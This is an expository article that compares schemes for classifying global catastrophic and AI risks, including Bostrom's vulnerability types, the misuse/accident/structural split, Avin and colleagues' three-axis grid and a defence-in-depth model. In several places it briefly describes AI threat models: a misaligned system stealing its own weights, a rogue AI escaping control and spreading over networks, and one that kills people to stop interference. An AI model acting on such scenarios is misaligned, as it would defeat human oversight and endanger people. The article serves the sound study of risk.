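# Multi-axis schemes for classifying global catastrophic and AI risks

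## What risk classifications are for, and two that use one axis

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills or seriously harms a large share of humanity. An existential risk is the risk of human extinction or of a permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and most researchers treat it as the extreme end of global catastrophic risk. Nuclear war, pandemics, asteroid impacts, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI) appear on most lists of these risks. Researchers have proposed many ways to classify them, which differ considerably, partly because they serve different purposes.

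Sundaram and Mani (2025), in *Existential Risk and Global Catastrophic Risk*, a review for two international bodies concerned with disasters and science, found several thresholds in use for how much harm counts as a global catastrophe, and no agreement on any of them. An early threshold was 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of losses. Later proposals set it at 10% or 25% of the world's population. Covid-19, with 7 million recorded deaths and perhaps 20 million in all, passes the first threshold on the higher count but is far below the others. The 1918 influenza is also below the 10% threshold, since even the highest estimate is that it killed 5.4% of the people then alive.

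Comparing classifications takes a few more terms, which sorting laundry can illustrate. A scheme is any system for sorting things (here, risks) into categories, whether a list, a tree or a grid. An axis is one question asked of every item, with a fixed set of possible answers, such as "white or coloured?" A second axis might be "hot wash or cold?" Crossing the two gives a grid of four cells, each of which is one combination of answers, such as white and hot. A scheme is exhaustive if every item falls into at least one category. The laundry scheme is not exhaustive if the pile includes a leather jacket, which belongs in neither wash. A scheme is exclusive if no item falls into more than one category, so a red-and-white striped shirt that counts as both white and coloured would make this one non-exclusive.

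### Three uses

One use of a risk classification is to find risks. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) reviews techniques from other safety-critical industries, including typologies and taxonomies, for companies that aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with roughly human breadth of ability. Someone who works through the categories will notice when one is empty, and can ask whether the danger is absent or nobody has looked for it. The paper found no public sign in 2023 that any of these companies had a taxonomy of catastrophic risks. That has changed somewhat. In 2025, twelve companies issued or updated frameworks for managing the risks of their most capable models, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A scheme used to find risks needs above all to be exhaustive, because a risk without a category is easy to miss.

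A scheme can also help people choose remedies. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, which sets out Google DeepMind's approach, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) grouped risks by whatever makes the countermeasures differ. This gave four areas: misuse, misalignment (the AI system knowingly causes harm its developer did not intend), mistakes and structural risks. Misuse and misalignment are separate because the adversary differs. A developer counters a hostile user by restricting access and watching for suspicious requests, and a hostile model by improving training and treating the model as an untrusted insider. The four areas can overlap and do not cover every risk, and Shah and colleagues decline to call them a categorization. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help it steal its own weights, the numbers that make up the model. Shah and colleagues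 would then apply the remedies for both areas, so the overlap causes few problems.

The DeepMind paper uses the same four areas to divide the work. It addresses misuse and misalignment, and leaves out mistakes, on the expectation that ordinary safety engineering will contain them, and structural risks, which a developer can do little about alone. Different organisations also need a common vocabulary. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) sorts risks into five areas of impact so that regulators, companies and researchers can compare findings and set priorities, though it acknowledges that a single incident often involves several areas. Dividing the work can also leave gaps. Sundaram and Mani observe that governments and international bodies mostly deal with catastrophic risk one hazard at a time, and that the drivers and vulnerabilities that turn a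 hazard into a catastrophe get less systematic attention.

Some schemes sort risks by outcome. In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom divided existential risks into "bangs", "crunches", "shrieks" and "whimpers", according to how humanity's future would be lost. Sundaram and Mani think that schemes based on causes and processes are more informative for anyone trying to prevent a catastrophe. Two short schemes of this kind have had wide influence.

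### Bostrom's four vulnerabilities

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Bostrom (2019) compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. His hypothesis is that continued technological development will at some point make devastation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from acting illegally, no reliable mechanism exists for solving global coordination problems, and human motives vary so widely that some people, the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilization even if doing so badly harmed them. Devastation here means the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in world economic output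 that lasts over a decade. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true.

He distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- Type-1: a technology is so destructive and so easy to use that the apocalyptic residual makes devastation extremely likely. In "easy nukes", anybody can set off a nuclear explosion with glass, metal and a battery.
- Type-2a: powerful actors are able to devastate civilization and face incentives to do it. In "safe first strike", neither nuclear power can protect its weapons from a surprise attack, so whichever side attacks first comes through relatively unscathed.
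- Type-2b: a great many actors face incentives to do something slightly damaging, and the combined effect is devastation. In "worse global warming", the climate is so sensitive that ordinary emissions raise temperatures by 15 or 20°C.
- Type-0: a technology carries a hidden risk, so that its discovery leads by default to accidental devastation. In "surprising strangelets", a physics experiment starts a reaction that converts the planet into strange matter, an exotic form of matter.

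This list can be read as one axis, capability distribution, which is how many actors, and of what kind, are able to cause a catastrophe. The list is useful in practice because the types call for different responses. Type-1 calls for preventive policing, with surveillance close enough to intercept anyone who starts preparing an attack. Domestic policing does not help against Type-2a, where the states themselves are the danger, and Bostrom's answer is global governance strong enough to bind them. Type-2b also needs states to agree on rules, but enforcement can be looser because emissions build up slowly and a few polluters can be tolerated. Extra caution could help with Type-0 but would do almost nothing against Type-1 or Type-2b.

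In Bostrom's discussion, how much it helps to change people's motives depends on the type of risk. If a campaign halved the apocalyptic residual, he would expect Type-1 risk to fall by only 5 or 10%, because nobody knows how many willing destroyers a given technology would require, and the number could lie anywhere across several orders of magnitude. Halving a number moves it by about 0.3 of an order of magnitude. If the plausible range spans three to six orders, and each is equally likely, the halving makes the difference in only 5 to 10% of cases. With Type-2a, the relevant actors may be two superpowers, and a friendlier attitude in even a few capitals could help a great deal. For Type-2b, Bostrom imagines an action that saves each person some fraction of annual income but ruins civilization if half the world takes it. He guesses that a saving of under 1% would tempt enough people. If people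 became able to resist a saving of up to 2% instead of 1%, that would avert disaster only where the saving fell between those figures.

The types match their remedies less neatly than this suggests. If one release of a pathogen could kill billions, every state would have to police its own population, and a single state that refused would leave everyone exposed, so this Type-1 case also needs global governance. The typology also doesn't identify which technologies are black balls. Ćirković's *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* responds to Bostrom by proposing a map of possible technologies that would show the dangerous ones in advance.

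### Accidents, misuse and structure

The second scheme covers only AI and sorts harms by their cause. When Zwetsloot and Dafoe published *Thinking About Risks From AI* in 2019, most analysts used two categories, misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people using AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, as when somebody fabricates a video to disrupt an election. Accidents are harms from AI systems behaving in unintended ways, as when a self-driving car misreads its surroundings and crashes.

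Zwetsloot and Dafoe granted that the pair had been useful, but objected that both categories direct attention to the last step before the harm: the person who misused the system or the system that failed. Technology can also do damage by changing the situation in which people make decisions. One prominent account holds that Europe's railways helped cause the First World War, because interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing decisions about mobilization. Historians still argue over how much this mattered, but nobody misused the railways, and the trains ran as intended. Structural risk is risk of this kind, which arises from incentives and interactions among actors, without any single fault or ill intent.

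The three kinds of risk differ in which change to a single agent, if any, would greatly reduce the danger. Changing one malicious person's motives or access would do so for misuse, and a more careful or competent engineer would do so for an accident. If the cause is structural, changing any one agent would leave the risk about the same.

AI might make it easier to track submarines and mobile missiles, which could push a state that fears losing its deterrent to escalate first in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the fighting. Existing pressures also shape how people build AI. In 2018 an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian. Investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough to brake, although commentators had first blamed its vision system. Engineers had switched off the emergency braking because they worried that an oversensitive system would make the car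 look bad beside its competitors, at a time when their unit feared closure.

The remedies and the relevant experts differ by perspective. For misuse, the remedies are limits on access and publication, and the experts are specialists in fields such as biotechnology, where the same discovery can be used to heal or to harm. For accidents, the remedies are more robust and interpretable systems, and the experts are machine-learning engineers. For structure, Zwetsloot and Dafoe wanted shared norms and institutions, along with social scientists and historians who study how bad outcomes arise without anyone wanting them.

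They offered structure as a complement to the other two perspectives. The Uber crash shows why, since it was an accident that also had structural causes. Later writers have often treated structure as a third category. *Risk management in the Artificial Intelligence Act* (2022), a legal paper, lists accident, misuse and structural risks side by side. The DeepMind paper, which Dafoe co-authored, makes structural risks one of its four areas. A follow-up post, *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, says that one could define a category of risks in which structural causes are especially important, but that its boundaries would be vague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* organizes its chapter on risks around three similar categories, which are malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks (those that result from widespread deployment across society).

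### Why keep to one axis

One-axis schemes remain in use because they are convenient. A minister, an engineer and a journalist can all remember three categories after hearing them once, and each category suggests something to do. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter, uses three causal categories (misuse, misalignment and systemic risks) to explain the risks and show where intervention might work, though it calls risk classification "inherently multi-dimensional" and rates severity separately. A grid of three axes with four answers each has 64 cells, and a fourth axis raises that to 256. Nobody will remember most of them, and some may describe nothing real. For a first conversation about what could go wrong, the short list is probably better.

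Bostrom's list is short, but it does not keep to one axis. The types differ in who is able to cause the harm, in what those actors want and in what they know:

| Type | Who is able to cause the harm | What they want | What they know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type-1 | Very many individuals or small groups | Destruction, even at high cost to themselves | That the act is destructive |
| Type-2a | A few powerful actors, usually states | Ordinary aims, such as not being attacked first | That the act is destructive, or might be |
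| Type-2b | A great many actors, each insignificant alone | Money, status, convenience | Perhaps that they do some harm; the incentive remains |
| Type-0 | Whoever first uses the technology | Benefits they expect to exceed the costs | Nothing of the true danger |

The definition of Type-1 already depends on two of these columns. Bostrom locates the danger in the overlap between the apocalyptic residual and the "empowered actors", those able to do the damage. He finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an undeterrable residual. In a world of eight billion, that is over 8,000 people, far too many if each can destroy a city. If only a handful of actors have the means, the expected number who belong to the residual is close to zero at the same proportion. Type-2a is dangerous with so few actors only because the incentives would lead people with ordinary motives to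 do the damage.

Type-0 depends on what the actors know about the danger, and Bostrom had to add a condition to keep it separate from Type-2a. His first illustration starts from a worry of the physicist Edward Teller, who wondered in 1942 whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Calculations correctly indicated that it would not. In 1954, however, American scientists predicted a yield of 6 megatons for the Castle Bravo test and got 15, because they had wrongly assumed that one isotope of lithium would play no part. Bostrom imagines that the earlier calculation had contained such a mistake and calls the result "Castle Bravissimo". If the scientists had instead known of a 1% chance of ignition and had needed ten more years to settle the matter, they might have gone ahead anyway for fear that Germany would get the bomb first, and the case would fit Type-2a. Bostrom therefore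 limits Type-0 to cases of bad luck, in which the key actors would have proceeded even if they had been well coordinated. He places a race to build superintelligent machines, in which a developer launches an unsafe system rather than lose its lead, under Type-2a. In a footnote he adds that Type-0 could count as the limiting case of Type-1, in which devastation requires no ill-intentioned actors.

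Each type therefore combines answers to at least three questions, and a single label can convey them all only when the answers occur in the expected combinations. A classification could instead give each question its own axis and add axes for other questions, such as what breaks or who is accountable.

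## Classifying a catastrophe by what breaks, how it spreads and why prevention fails

Bostrom's four types all concern technologies, so they exclude asteroid impacts and volcanic eruptions. In *Classifying global catastrophic risks*, Avin, Wintle and colleagues (2018) set out to cover natural and human-made catastrophes in one scheme. Most earlier research had followed one scenario at a time from a triggering event to mass death, usually within a single discipline, and Avin and colleagues knew of no method for combining the results. They therefore classified every scenario on the same three axes: what breaks, how the damage spreads around the world, and why people fail to prevent or limit it.

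The first example is a large asteroid. People lack the technology to deflect it, so prevention fails. The impact throws up dust that spreads around the world. The dust blocks sunlight for so long that the global food system fails, and people cannot make up the loss.

| Axis | Groups | The asteroid case |
|---|---|---|
| Critical system (what breaks) | Physical, biogeochemical, cellular, anatomical, whole organism, ecological, sociotechnological | The global food system |
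| Spread mechanism (how a local failure becomes a global one) | Natural global scale, human networks, replicators | Dust in the atmosphere |
| Prevention failure (why nobody stopped it) | Individual, interpersonal, institutional, beyond institutional | No means of deflecting the asteroid |

A scenario may have several answers on the same axis. In the asteroid case, people have also failed to prepare a food supply that could survive the dark, which is another failure on the third axis. A risk can therefore occupy many cells at once, and Avin and colleagues did not try to assign each risk to a single cell.

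### Critical systems

A critical system is any system or process whose disturbance beyond some limit could sharply reduce humanity's ability to survive in its current form. Critical systems fall into a hierarchy of seven groups, in which higher systems rely on lower ones. From lowest to highest, the groups are physical conditions; the biogeochemical cycles that move substances such as carbon and water through air, sea and living things; cells; anatomical systems; whole organisms; ecosystems; and sociotechnological systems such as food supply and health care.

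Failures low in the hierarchy threaten survival directly, because people cannot live long without working cells or organs. The systems at the top keep the population at its present size and help it withstand shocks. If they fail, the resulting harm, such as a long interruption of water and electricity or social unrest after a disaster, could hurt more people than the original damage did.

The list builds on research into planetary boundaries, which proposes safe limits for the natural processes that keep Earth's environment stable. Avin and colleagues wanted it to be comprehensive with little overlap, but they acknowledge that some systems overlap. Ocean acidity, for example, is closely tied to the water, carbon and sulphur cycles. An acidifying ocean could therefore count as a breach of one system or of four, so the number of systems a scenario seems to threaten depends partly on how finely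 the list divides them.

The definition also refers to a limit without specifying it. Avin and colleagues hope that specialists will define safe bounds for each critical system, as researchers have done with planetary boundaries. Until then, someone using the scheme can tell that the food system might fail, but not how many bad harvests it could survive.

### Spread mechanisms

A crop failure in one region falls far short of a global catastrophe. In the most severe scenarios, some mechanism spreads the failure to the rest of the world. Avin and colleagues gave spread its own axis so that researchers would study these mechanisms, and ways to control them, as a separate subject.

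The natural group includes events large enough to affect the whole planet directly, and the air and water currents that can carry dust or toxins. Human networks include air travel and digital communications. A cyberattack could spread through such networks fast enough to shut down health and security systems and disrupt mines and power plants. Replicators multiply by copying. They include viruses and bacteria, but Avin and colleagues also count computer worms and ideas that encourage people to pass them on, and they stress that the spread of knowledge can itself be dangerous. Someone who learned biology from online forums might make a pathogen at home and release it, by accident or on purpose.

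These groups mix routes, such as air currents and airports, with replicators, which travel and always need a route. The paper's own examples pair the two: a fish virus with ocean currents, a bacterium with the air transport network, and an ideology with human contact. A natural pandemic falls under all three groups because the pathogen multiplies, drifts through air or water, and travels with passengers. The distinction is still useful in practice, since closing an airport removes a route, while a vaccine slows the multiplication.

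### Prevention failures

The first two axes draw mainly on natural science and engineering. The third covers human failings at four levels, from the individual to matters beyond the reach of any one institution. Avin and colleagues took an approach similar to that of the Sendai Framework for Disaster Risk Reduction, which 187 UN member states adopted in 2015. The framework was designed for natural disasters but covers many of the human factors that make a society vulnerable. Their list of failings is not meant to be exhaustive, and its categories can overlap, since short-term thinking, for instance, affects both individuals and institutions. Political conflicts and rival ideas of justice keep states from cooperating and sharing costs.

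The Fukushima nuclear accident illustrates an institutional failure, though its scope was local. The authorities that supervised Japan's nuclear industry were also responsible for promoting it. People moved between the industry and its regulator, and groupthink made matters worse. Classifying the accident under earthquakes and tsunamis would leave out these institutional causes.

Avin and colleagues consider existing arrangements weakest for new technologies. The World Health Organization and a large body of research address natural pandemics, but institutions for emerging technologies were only beginning to form in 2018. The usual responses to disaster, such as compensation and rebuilding, also help little when events move too fast for a response and there is no second chance.

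Even the asteroid is hard to place on this axis, and Avin and colleagues do not assign it a level. A deflection system might be missing because a space agency plans only for the short term, which is an institutional failure, or because states refuse to share the cost, which is a problem beyond any one institution.

### Eight scenarios and the loss of sunlight

They tried out the first two axes on eight scenarios, which they chose because they were familiar, plausible and a mixture of natural and human-made:

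- asteroid impact
- volcanic super-eruption
- natural pandemic
- ecosystem collapse
- nuclear war
- bioengineered pathogen
- weaponized AI
- geoengineering termination shock, which is the rapid warming that would follow if a programme to cool the planet by blocking sunlight suddenly stopped

Each cell of the table pairs a critical system with a spread mechanism and holds a letter for every scenario likely to undermine that system by that means. The cell colours run from grey for no scenarios, through two shades of pink, to red for three or more. The letter for a natural pandemic, for example, appears in the cells that pair anatomical systems with biological replicators, human networks, and dispersal by air and water. People can look up a risk's categories, as they would with a one-axis list, but they can also start from a cell and see which risks share it.

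The main result is that three catastrophes with very different causes, studied by different specialists, could all block sunlight. An asteroid impact, a super-eruption or a nuclear war could fill the upper atmosphere with dust, volcanic particles or soot. With less sunlight reaching the ground, perhaps for years, harvests would fail and a great many people might starve. *What could go wrong?*, a survey of published lists of catastrophes, also describes the food system as the one most notably exposed to many of its eight scenarios.

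Considering the three hazards together strengthens the case for investing in foods that need no sunlight, such as mushrooms grown on dead wood. A second table places six strategies on the same two axes: asteroid deflection, digital resilience, food production without photosynthesis, limits on human contact during a pandemic, nuclear disarmament, and restrictions on the spread of risky technologies. Deflection and disarmament would each prevent one cause of darkness, but none of the six would prevent an eruption. Only the foods that need no sunlight would help after all three events, although they would not prevent deaths from nuclear blasts.

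Suppose that a sunless winter would starve the same number of people whichever of the three causes produced it, and that a perfect system for deflecting asteroids would cost the same as a food programme that could save 40% of those people. The food programme would save more lives on average if asteroids accounted for less than 40% of the total probability of such a winter. If the three causes were equally likely, for example, asteroid deflection would prevent a third of the expected starvation deaths, while the food programme would prevent 40%.

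Avin and colleagues treat a red cell as a reason for a fuller comparison. They accept that relevance to several risks does not by itself make a measure a priority, because probability, effectiveness and cost also matter. The tables include none of these quantities, and a cell turns red once it contains three letters, however likely or unlikely the scenarios are.

Estimates of the probabilities differ widely, at least for volcanoes. Sundaram and Mani report that the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from a volcano this century at 1 in 10,000, whereas Cassidy and Mani put the chance of an eruption that threatens civilization as high as 1 in 6. Part of the gap is presumably because the figures are for outcomes of different severity. But which figure someone relies on could greatly change how valuable they think the new foods are.

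### Finding experts and unknown risks

Setting priorities is one of three uses that Avin and colleagues propose. They point out that a range of threats could create not only a need for food but also a need to control the spread of dangerous technologies, protect digital systems from error and attack, or keep society working while contact between people is restricted. Two years after the paper appeared, the Covid-19 pandemic forced governments to attempt the last of these.

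They also drew the categories with academic fields in mind, so that an official facing a sudden threat could quickly see which disciplines to bring together. For an asteroid, the official would use the first two axes to identify specialists in the atmosphere and agriculture, and the third to identify people who study institutions and law, whom the official might otherwise forget. The categories match disciplines only roughly, since many critical systems need expertise from more than one.

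The remaining use is to search for risks that nobody has thought of yet. Seven groups of systems and three groups of spread mechanisms give 21 cells, and the four levels of prevention failure raise that to 84. But a scenario may have several answers on each axis. There are 127 ways to pick one or more of the seven system groups, 7 ways to pick from the three mechanism groups and 15 ways to pick from the four levels, which makes 13,335 combinations. Many of these will not describe anything real, but researchers can start with the familiar ones and work outwards.

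Volcanoes suggest what such a search might find. The usual concern is a super-eruption that darkens the sky, but a researcher working through the grid would also ask whether an eruption could do global damage through human networks. According to a 2021 study that Sundaram and Mani describe, a much smaller eruption near a cluster of shipping lanes and submarine cables might have effects worldwide. The study used a different typology, so it doesn't prove that the grid leads to discoveries, but it does show that harm from a familiar hazard can spread in a neglected way.

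The scheme is less well suited to finding an entirely new kind of danger. Avin and colleagues admit that even a complete search of the grid would not rule out surprises. The axes list only known systems and means of spread, so a catastrophe involving any other would have no cell. A grey cell is also weak evidence of safety, because it means only that none of the eight chosen scenarios is likely to occur there.

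### The axis that nobody has filled in

Neither table includes the third axis. Avin and colleagues say that such a table is possible in principle but hard to produce, because prevention failures divide the scenarios into finer ones. "Natural pandemic" has a single letter. A pandemic might begin because a government spent too little on monitoring disease in animals, or because a pathogen escaped from a laboratory. The two could damage the same systems and spread by the same means, so they would occupy the same cells, but they call for different precautions. (A laboratory escape also sits oddly under the word "natural", even when the pathogen came from nature.)

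The laboratory escape can be classified further by why prevention failed. A technician may have lacked skill or misjudged the danger. The laboratory may have had too few staff, or incentives that rewarded speed over care. Outside bodies may have failed to monitor it or to enforce the rules. These failures can all occur together, as several causes did in the Uber crash.

The third axis is also difficult to apply because it requires a different kind of information from the first two. A specialist can tell from physics or biology that dust blocks sunlight and that a virus spreads through the air. But which failure of prevention lets a catastrophe happen depends on the particular history, and a catastrophe that has not happened has none. Short-term thinking, for example, could contribute to any of the eight scenarios. If every scenario received a letter at every level, the axis would no longer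 distinguish among them. To be useful, it would probably need judgements about which failures are most likely or easiest to correct.

Without the third axis, the tables also cannot distinguish accident from malice. An amateur who makes a pathogen might leak it by accident or release it deliberately, and what breaks and how it spreads could be the same either way. Only the prevention failures would differ, such as poor containment for the leak and lax control over dangerous materials for the deliberate release. A risk's position on the two axes that Avin and colleagues tabulated therefore does not determine whether it is an accident, misuse or a structural risk.

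Liu, Lauta and Maas divide human failings differently in a chapter of *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson, 2024). They classify vulnerabilities, meaning weaknesses that make humanity more likely to succumb to a threat, by their origin. Some exist because of what human beings are or where they live. Others result from a failure to act, badly chosen action or deliberate design. This scheme at least accounts for intention, though it doesn't identify the level at which someone should have acted.

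Avin and colleagues expected others to complete the third axis as part of a live version of the scheme. They proposed that experts on each system, spread mechanism and type of prevention write short summaries with references to the evidence. Editors would make the language consistent, credit contributors and keep everything in a central repository, which people would update as knowledge and technology changed. One example they drew on was the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, an online reference work written by specialists.

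No one appears to have published either the completed axis or the live version. Beard and Hobson's anthology also reprints the 2018 paper, with a note from Avin and colleagues that they have not updated the text since before the pandemic. In their 2025 review of the field, Sundaram and Mani described the scheme in its original form. The closest existing project may be TERRA, a semi-automated tool for reviewing literature on existential and global catastrophic risk, which several of the same researchers helped to build. It gathers the kind of evidence the repository would need, but the proposal also called for experts to write summaries and editors to maintain them.

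The paper has had more influence on how researchers think about risk. Beard and Hobson credit it with providing a framework for much of the research at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, where its authors worked. Sundaram and Mani place it within a wider shift from studying individual hazards to studying the systems they damage, including how failures cascade from one system to another.

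### How far the scheme covers AI

Weaponized AI is one of Avin and colleagues' eight scenarios. They also mention accidents in advanced AI, which are not among the eight, and describe both dangers as more speculative than nuclear winter or an engineered pandemic. They discuss cyberattacks and computer worms when explaining how failures spread, but without mentioning AI systems that might carry out the attacks or write the worms.

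The table therefore omits the danger that some researchers rank highest. According to Sundaram and Mani, Ord estimated in 2020 that unaligned AI had about a 1 in 10 chance of causing an existential catastrophe this century, a higher chance than any other source of risk. Such a catastrophe might come from a rogue AI, one that pursues aims its makers did not want and escapes their control.

How a rogue AI would spread is fairly clear, but what it would break is much less so. The system could copy itself across computer networks, so it would count as a replicator on a human network. Dust from an asteroid blocks sunlight however people respond, whereas a capable AI system could pick its targets and change them when people defended themselves, so almost any critical system might break. Putting a letter in nearly every cell would perhaps be accurate, but it would give little help to anyone choosing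 what to protect.

In some scenarios, no critical system has to fail. A permanent dictatorship that relied on AI surveillance could destroy humanity's prospects while farms, hospitals and power stations kept working. A political system presumably belongs in the sociotechnological group, but the dictatorship would be working as its rulers intended. The definition of a critical system centres on survival, and only the words "in its current form" could cover such a case.

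AI also affects the other scenarios. *What could go wrong?* describes a 2024 exercise in which 32 scientists narrowed 96 emerging issues to the 15 they thought most important. These included integrating AI into nuclear weapons systems and using it in bioengineering arms races. On the grid, those dangers belong with nuclear war and the bioengineered pathogen, so a reader looking under the letter for weaponized AI would not find them.

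The same survey covers a 2023 report for the UN's disaster risk office, in which Stauffer and colleagues selected ten hazards that could escalate into global catastrophes. They treated AI, like climate change, as a driver of risk across hazards rather than as one of the ten. Users of the grid could show this by marking each cell where AI makes a breach or its spread more likely. They would still need the third axis for cases where AI weakens prevention, for example by leaving officers less time to check whether a warning of nuclear attack is false.

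## Classifying a catastrophe by the stage at which it could be stopped

Avin and colleagues' tables can put scenarios that need different precautions in the same cells. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) instead classifies risks by the points at which people could intervene. Its scheme covers only human extinction, not other global catastrophes.

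Harmful events happen all the time, and almost none of them could kill everyone. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues explain this by three layers of defence. People tend to avoid or discourage activities that hurt them, which is prevention. If damage begins anyway, they can work together to contain it, which is response. And if most of humanity dies, scattered survivors, some with several years of stored food, might rebuild, which is resilience. A risk of extinction has to get past all three layers, and each layer supplies one axis:

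| Question | Defence layer | Classes |
|---|---|---|
| How does it start causing damage? | Prevention | Natural, unseen, accident, malicious, latent, commons, conflict |
| How does it reach global scale? | Response | Large, leverage, cascading |
| How does it reach everyone? | Resilience | Ubiquity, vector, agency, habitat, capability |

Each risk falls into one class in each row, so the grid has 105 cells. The boundaries between layers are not sharp, and one measure may help at several stages.

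### How it starts

Natural risks, such as asteroid impacts, begin without human activity. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues sort other risks by how many people it takes to cause the harm, and by whether those people foresee or intend it.

| | Nobody foresees the harm | People foresee it but do not intend it | People intend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few people | Unseen: a physics experiment with an unknown danger | Accident: an engineered pathogen escapes from a laboratory | Malicious: terrorists release a pathogen |
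| Many people | Latent: a widely used product turns out to be deadly, as asbestos did on a smaller scale | Commons: countries fail to act together on global warming | Conflict: war or genocide |

The line between few and many people is somewhere around 100,000 or a million. Its vagueness seldom matters, because most plausible risks need either far fewer people (a company or a military unit) or far more (the population of a major power). The scheme puts knowledge and intention on one scale because, although they are separate questions, nobody can intend a harm without being aware of it.

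This grid separates some of what Bostrom's types combine. It also classifies a war between two hostile superpowers as conflict, which involves many people, whereas Bostrom treats the superpowers as a few powerful actors.

The classes require different kinds of prevention. Regular searches for new hazards help with unseen and latent risks. Fail-safe design and compulsory insurance help with accidents, and international institutions help with commons and conflict risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that their classes do not show whether anyone will carry out these policies, and they refer readers to Avin and colleagues' list of prevention failures for that question.

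### How it reaches global scale

Avin and colleagues' spread mechanisms describe how damage spreads, while the scaling axis concerns the opportunities to interrupt it, counted from when people could first react.

Large risks are global from the start. An asteroid impact, for example, has no smaller stage at which people could respond, so only measures taken in advance can help. Leverage risks grow in a few big steps, usually through systems that concentrate power or control, such as the chain of command for nuclear weapons. This leaves few chances to intervene, but blocking even one step could make a great difference.

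Cascading risks grow in many moderate steps, as epidemics do, and give people the most chances to respond. Early action is especially valuable when growth is exponential. If cases double every week, a response that begins three weeks sooner faces an eighth as many cases. A cascade is harder to stop if it prevents cooperation, goes unnoticed for a long time, or moves too fast for anyone to react. It can also disable the planned response, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues advise against storing a power-cut plan on a computer.

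### How it reaches everyone

Some risks would kill everyone directly. Among these, a ubiquity risk is present everywhere people could live, like a deadly burst of gamma rays. A vector risk travels with people, as a pathogen does. An agency risk involves someone, human or not, who deliberately tries to reach everybody.

Other risks would leave survivors who would eventually die out. Habitat risks ruin the environment, for instance by stopping harvests for many years. Capability risks remove something that society needs in the long run. For example, a civilization that collapsed and never recovered might later be destroyed by a danger that a more advanced one would have avoided easily.

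Isolated, self-sufficient shelters could protect people against vector risks and some habitat risks. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues report one researcher's view that new shelters would add little, because submarine crews, remote peoples and existing shelters already provide some of this protection. *No Place to Hide?* assessed how well different places would withstand seven kinds of global catastrophe and found none resilient to all of them. Australia did well in the widest range of scenarios, but people there would still depend on continued trade and cooperation with other countries.

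Cotton-Barratt and colleagues classify five examples in full:

| Scenario | Origin | Scaling | Endgame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists release an engineered pathogen | Malicious | Cascading | Vector |
| An asteroid causes a long winter | Natural | Large | Habitat |
| A false alarm starts a nuclear war, followed by nuclear winter | Accident | Leverage | Habitat |
| A conventional war turns nuclear, and civilization never recovers | Conflict | Leverage | Capability |
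| An AI system improves unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its aims | Unseen | Leverage | Agency |

Nuclear war appears twice, with different origins and endings, because the term is too broad to describe a single scenario. The scheme can place each risk in a single cell only because it classifies whole scenarios.

A scenario's class can also change as people learn more. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues called the AI scenario "unseen" to the extent that nobody knew of a machine-learning algorithm that could behave this way. Developers such as Google DeepMind now plan for misaligned systems, so "accident" may be the better label today.

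### Multiplying the stages

Because the stages come in order, each layer acts as a filter on whatever got through the one before. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues write the probability *p* that a risk causes extinction within some period as a product:

*p* = *c* × *g* × *e*

Here *c* is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, *g* is the chance that the catastrophe becomes global if it happens, and *e* is the chance that it kills everyone if it becomes global.

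If, in an invented example of an engineered pandemic this century, *c* is 20%, *g* is 10% and *e* is 1%, their product is 0.02%, or 1 in 5,000. Halving any one factor reduces the product to 1 in 10,000. Equal cuts in percentage points have different effects, however. Taking half a point off *c* reduces the product by 2.5%, off *g* by 5% and off *e* by 50%. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore recommend asking which factor people can halve most often with the money available.

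They expect the best layer to spend on to change as spending grows, because the cheapest improvements to each layer are made first. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the first billion dollars spent on any layer halves its factor, the second cuts what is left by a quarter, and the third cuts what is then left by a tenth. Spending three billion on one layer would reduce the risk from 1 in 5,000 to about 1 in 15,000, while spending one billion on each layer would reduce it to 1 in 40,000. This is their case for defence in depth, or putting substantial effort into all three layers. It depends on a fairly large budget, since a small one may run out while one layer is still the best place to spend.

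The sequence also shows where protection is missing, which Avin and colleagues' tables do not. A factor close to 100% means that a layer stops almost nothing. That may be a reason to strengthen the layer, but this is not always possible. For a large asteroid, *g* is close to 100% and very hard to reduce, so Cotton-Barratt and colleagues would spend nothing on response and divide the money between deflection and food supplies.

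The last factor is the hardest to estimate because humanity has never gone extinct. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, finds it unclear whether nuclear war, pandemics or environmental damage could plausibly kill everyone, although it considers all three well worth preventing.

Some losses also occur without going through the sequence. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) uses a similar product for AI but adds a separate term for existential outcomes that involve no catastrophe. For example, people might gradually hand decisions to AI systems until they had permanently lost control of their future. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues leave existential risks other than extinction outside their scheme.

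### When the layers fail together

Halving one factor halves the total only if the other two stay the same. In the pandemic example, suppose that half of the possible catastrophes involve a mild pathogen that could never spread worldwide, and the other half involve one with a 20% chance of doing so, which averages to the 10% used for *g*. A programme that prevented only the mild ones would halve *c* but double *g*, so the risk of extinction would still be 1 in 5,000. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that preventing the more survivable catastrophes can make the remaining ones look harder to survive, even while the overall risk falls.

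One cause can also weaken several layers. The product is still valid, because *g* and *e* are conditional on the earlier failures, but people may mistakenly estimate each layer separately, under average conditions, and multiply the results.

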